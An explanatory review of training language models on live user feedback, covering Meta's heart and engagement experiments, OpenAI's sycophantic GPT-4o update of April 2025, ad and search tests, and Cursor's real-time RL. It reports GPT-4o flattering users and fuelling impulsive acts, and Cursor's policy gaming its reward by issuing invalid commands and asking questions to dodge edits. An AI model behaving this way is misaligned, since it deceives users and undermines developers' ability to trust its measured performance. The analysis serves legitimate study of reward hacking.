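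The researchers report a helpfulness loss of 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Differences between scores are more informative. A gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the more helpful of two answers about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means 52%. These figures are also uncertain, because all three policies had trained on the helpfulness model. The baseline's training gave it the most relative weight, so part of the baseline's lead may come from exploiting the model's errors.

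### What random assignment proves

Random assignment makes the groups of users alike on average, so a large difference in hearts must come from the policies. The policies differed only in the weight of the heart model, so the test isolates the effect of adding a learned human reward to the rewards already in use, which few of the language-model experiments do.

The statistical evidence is weaker for the 9.7% gain than for the 28% gain. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may send many prompts and leave many hearts. If correlation between prompts from the same person raised the variance by 17%, the 9.7% gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The 28% gain would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as large. Han and colleagues also trained only one policy at each weight, so the exact gains might differ in another training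 run.

The test does not show that users were better served. People leave a heart as they read an answer, usually before they have acted on it, and a warm goodbye can earn one without solving the user's problem. The researchers report no live results for retention, correctness or later regret, and the scores for helpfulness and safety got slightly worse. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, immediate ratings also rose while buyers made worse purchases.

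Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores. The helpfulness model might then allow the reward for a goodbye the user expects and block it for other goodbyes. They have not tested this, but in HERO, a similar constraint did better than a weighted sum on mathematical problems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

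The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI doesn't explain how the signal worked, but it presumably came from a model that predicts ratings, because nobody has rated the answers a policy writes during training.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's pre-release tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In small live tests, OpenAI tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well.

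The live tests were bound to favour a policy of this kind, because developers had trained it partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it by the same kind of rating. If people like flattery, a flattering policy earns a higher reward in training and also does better in the test, so the test can't show that the flattery is a problem.

Over the weekend after the release, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and restored the previous version over about 24 hours from Monday. It then promised to

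- test for sycophancy before each release
- block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if live tests look good
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- let volunteers try some versions early and comment on them

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

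### Evidence about the cause

OpenAI believes that the changes looked beneficial individually but together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the shift worse. The company calls this an early assessment, and its post-mortem does not compare versions trained with and without that data.

The explanation is plausible. In Meta's experiment, adding a heart model with a weight of 0.3 reduced the helpfulness model's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%, and the helpfulness score fell. But without a similar comparison for GPT-4o, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

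*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that people in the live test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it each day. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had thought the version seemed off, and three employees described an internal channel set up to discuss its sycophancy. But OpenAI says that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing.

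The reporters also learned that OpenAI's teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. This agrees with the post-mortem but does not independently confirm the cause, because both accounts come from the company's own investigation. The March version of the model suggests that the thumbs signal was not the only cause. OpenAI went back to that version, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later described the last couple of updates, which included the March version, as too sycophantic. If the thumbs signal was new in April, something else must have made the March version flatter people.

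### Return visits as a measure of benefit

Measuring retention would not have exposed the problem either, because the April version also brought people back more often. Frequent use can even accompany harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The MIT Media Lab stresses that such findings are correlations, and people who already felt worse may have used the chatbot more.

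Some users stayed attached to GPT-4o for much longer. When OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day and that some were protesting. OpenAI officials had struggled to contain its potential for harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. One user credited the model with talking him out of suicide, while plaintiffs in lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for suicides and mental breakdowns. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may therefore help less than OpenAI's first statement implied, because some people remain satisfied with a chatbot that others consider harmful to them.

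### Engagement with chat characters

Meta has run a longer series of live tests on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of which Meta tested after the public launch, usually on about 10% of traffic for a week. Meta trained the main reward model on annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which is average use among people who used them at all.

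Depth can be misleading even in a randomised test, because the new version may change who uses the product. Suppose 50 people in each group send ten messages each, and the new version also attracts ten casual users who send four each. The new version's average falls from 10 to 9 messages per person, although nobody has sent fewer messages.

The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged while depth fell by 2.9%. On users' conversations, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised. They now aim for about 60% on users' conversations and treat 65% as the limit. Engagement rose again with the next three versions, but the limit is based on a single failure and may not suit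 another product.

Most of these tests compared complete versions, which also differed in training data and features. In one test, letting characters produce images on request increased breadth by 1.7% by itself. The narrower tests are more informative about training. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting policy with reinforcement learning on prompts from either the latest version's conversations or older conversations. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. In another test, GRPO gave 1.52% more breadth than a form of DPO that trains on new answers. Every policy in these two tests used a learned reward, so the tests compare ways to use a reward model but don't measure the benefit of having one.

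### Clicks, purchases and lasting edits

In advertising, a user's reaction is closer to what the customer (the advertiser) wants. Meta offers advertisers a language model that rewrites the text of their ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) fitted a reward model to pairs of past ads with the same image, title and target audience but different text, treating the text with the higher click rate as preferred. It then trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty and a length penalty.

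The live test ran for ten weeks with 34,849 advertisers. Those given the model trained with reinforcement learning got 6.7% more clicks per view than those given a model trained only to imitate selected ads (p = 0.03). They also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. The researchers randomised and analysed the results by advertiser, which avoids treating each view of an ad as independent. However, the two models differed in their data as well as their training method, so part of the gain may come from the click data rather than from reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a reliable signal, and the test did not measure whether people were glad they had clicked.

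Search engines can track whether people find what they need. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) compared a policy trained with several rewards to a supervised baseline on the social platform RedNote, giving each group 10% of traffic. Engagement was higher with the policy, and the results suggested that people had to rephrase their searches less often. This is a better sign of success than a like, though people also stop searching when they give up.

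*PageLLM* (2025) reports a test lasting more than a week on an online shop with over 10 million users. The system improved all five measures, including purchases and failed sessions. During the rollout, however, the shop used one of the learned rewards to help rank results. The test therefore supports using the reward model to guide ranking, but provides little evidence about policies trained on it.

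Programmers show what they think of a model's edit by keeping or undoing it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In a live test, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company gives no error bars. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could have reduced complaints even if the code was no better. The company doesn't say whether it fits a separate reward model or turns users' responses into rewards directly.

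Cursor's developers also found two ways in which the policy gained reward without helping users. They had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the policy learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a penalty. The developers started counting these commands as failures. Later, the policy learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers changed the reward when they saw the policy making fewer edits.

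### Users or hired annotators

Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the people who use a chatbot. Users ask their own questions and know what they wanted. They also react to far more answers than a company could pay annotators to judge. Jackson and colleagues add that simulated users introduce errors that real users don't, and that simulating a person is much harder than simulating a computer.

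Live products also supply fresh data, which reward models need. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model from September 2024 on comparisons from three later batches of live chats with annotators, it was 50% to 51% accurate, no better than guessing. A model that had also trained on the December batch reached 67% on new examples from that batch. Because annotators made these judgements, the result supports collecting data often but doesn't show that users' reactions are better data than annotators' judgements.

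The same researchers prefer annotators' judgments to users' reactions as a reward signal. They tried models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or leave a thumbs-up, and found them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and reward the final answer, so the model scores long answers above questions. Users also leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, a problem similar to the one with hearts. Some kinds of conversation attract more positive reactions than others, so a model can predict reactions well by recognising the topic. It can also detect that a user was satisfied earlier and score the latest reply higher as a result.

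Nie and colleagues therefore use annotators' comparisons as the main reward, and use the models trained on users' reactions to help choose examples for supervised training. Users still supply most of the prompts, and live tests with users determine whether a new version is more engaging.

At present, Cursor usually receives a user's feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because people will be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.
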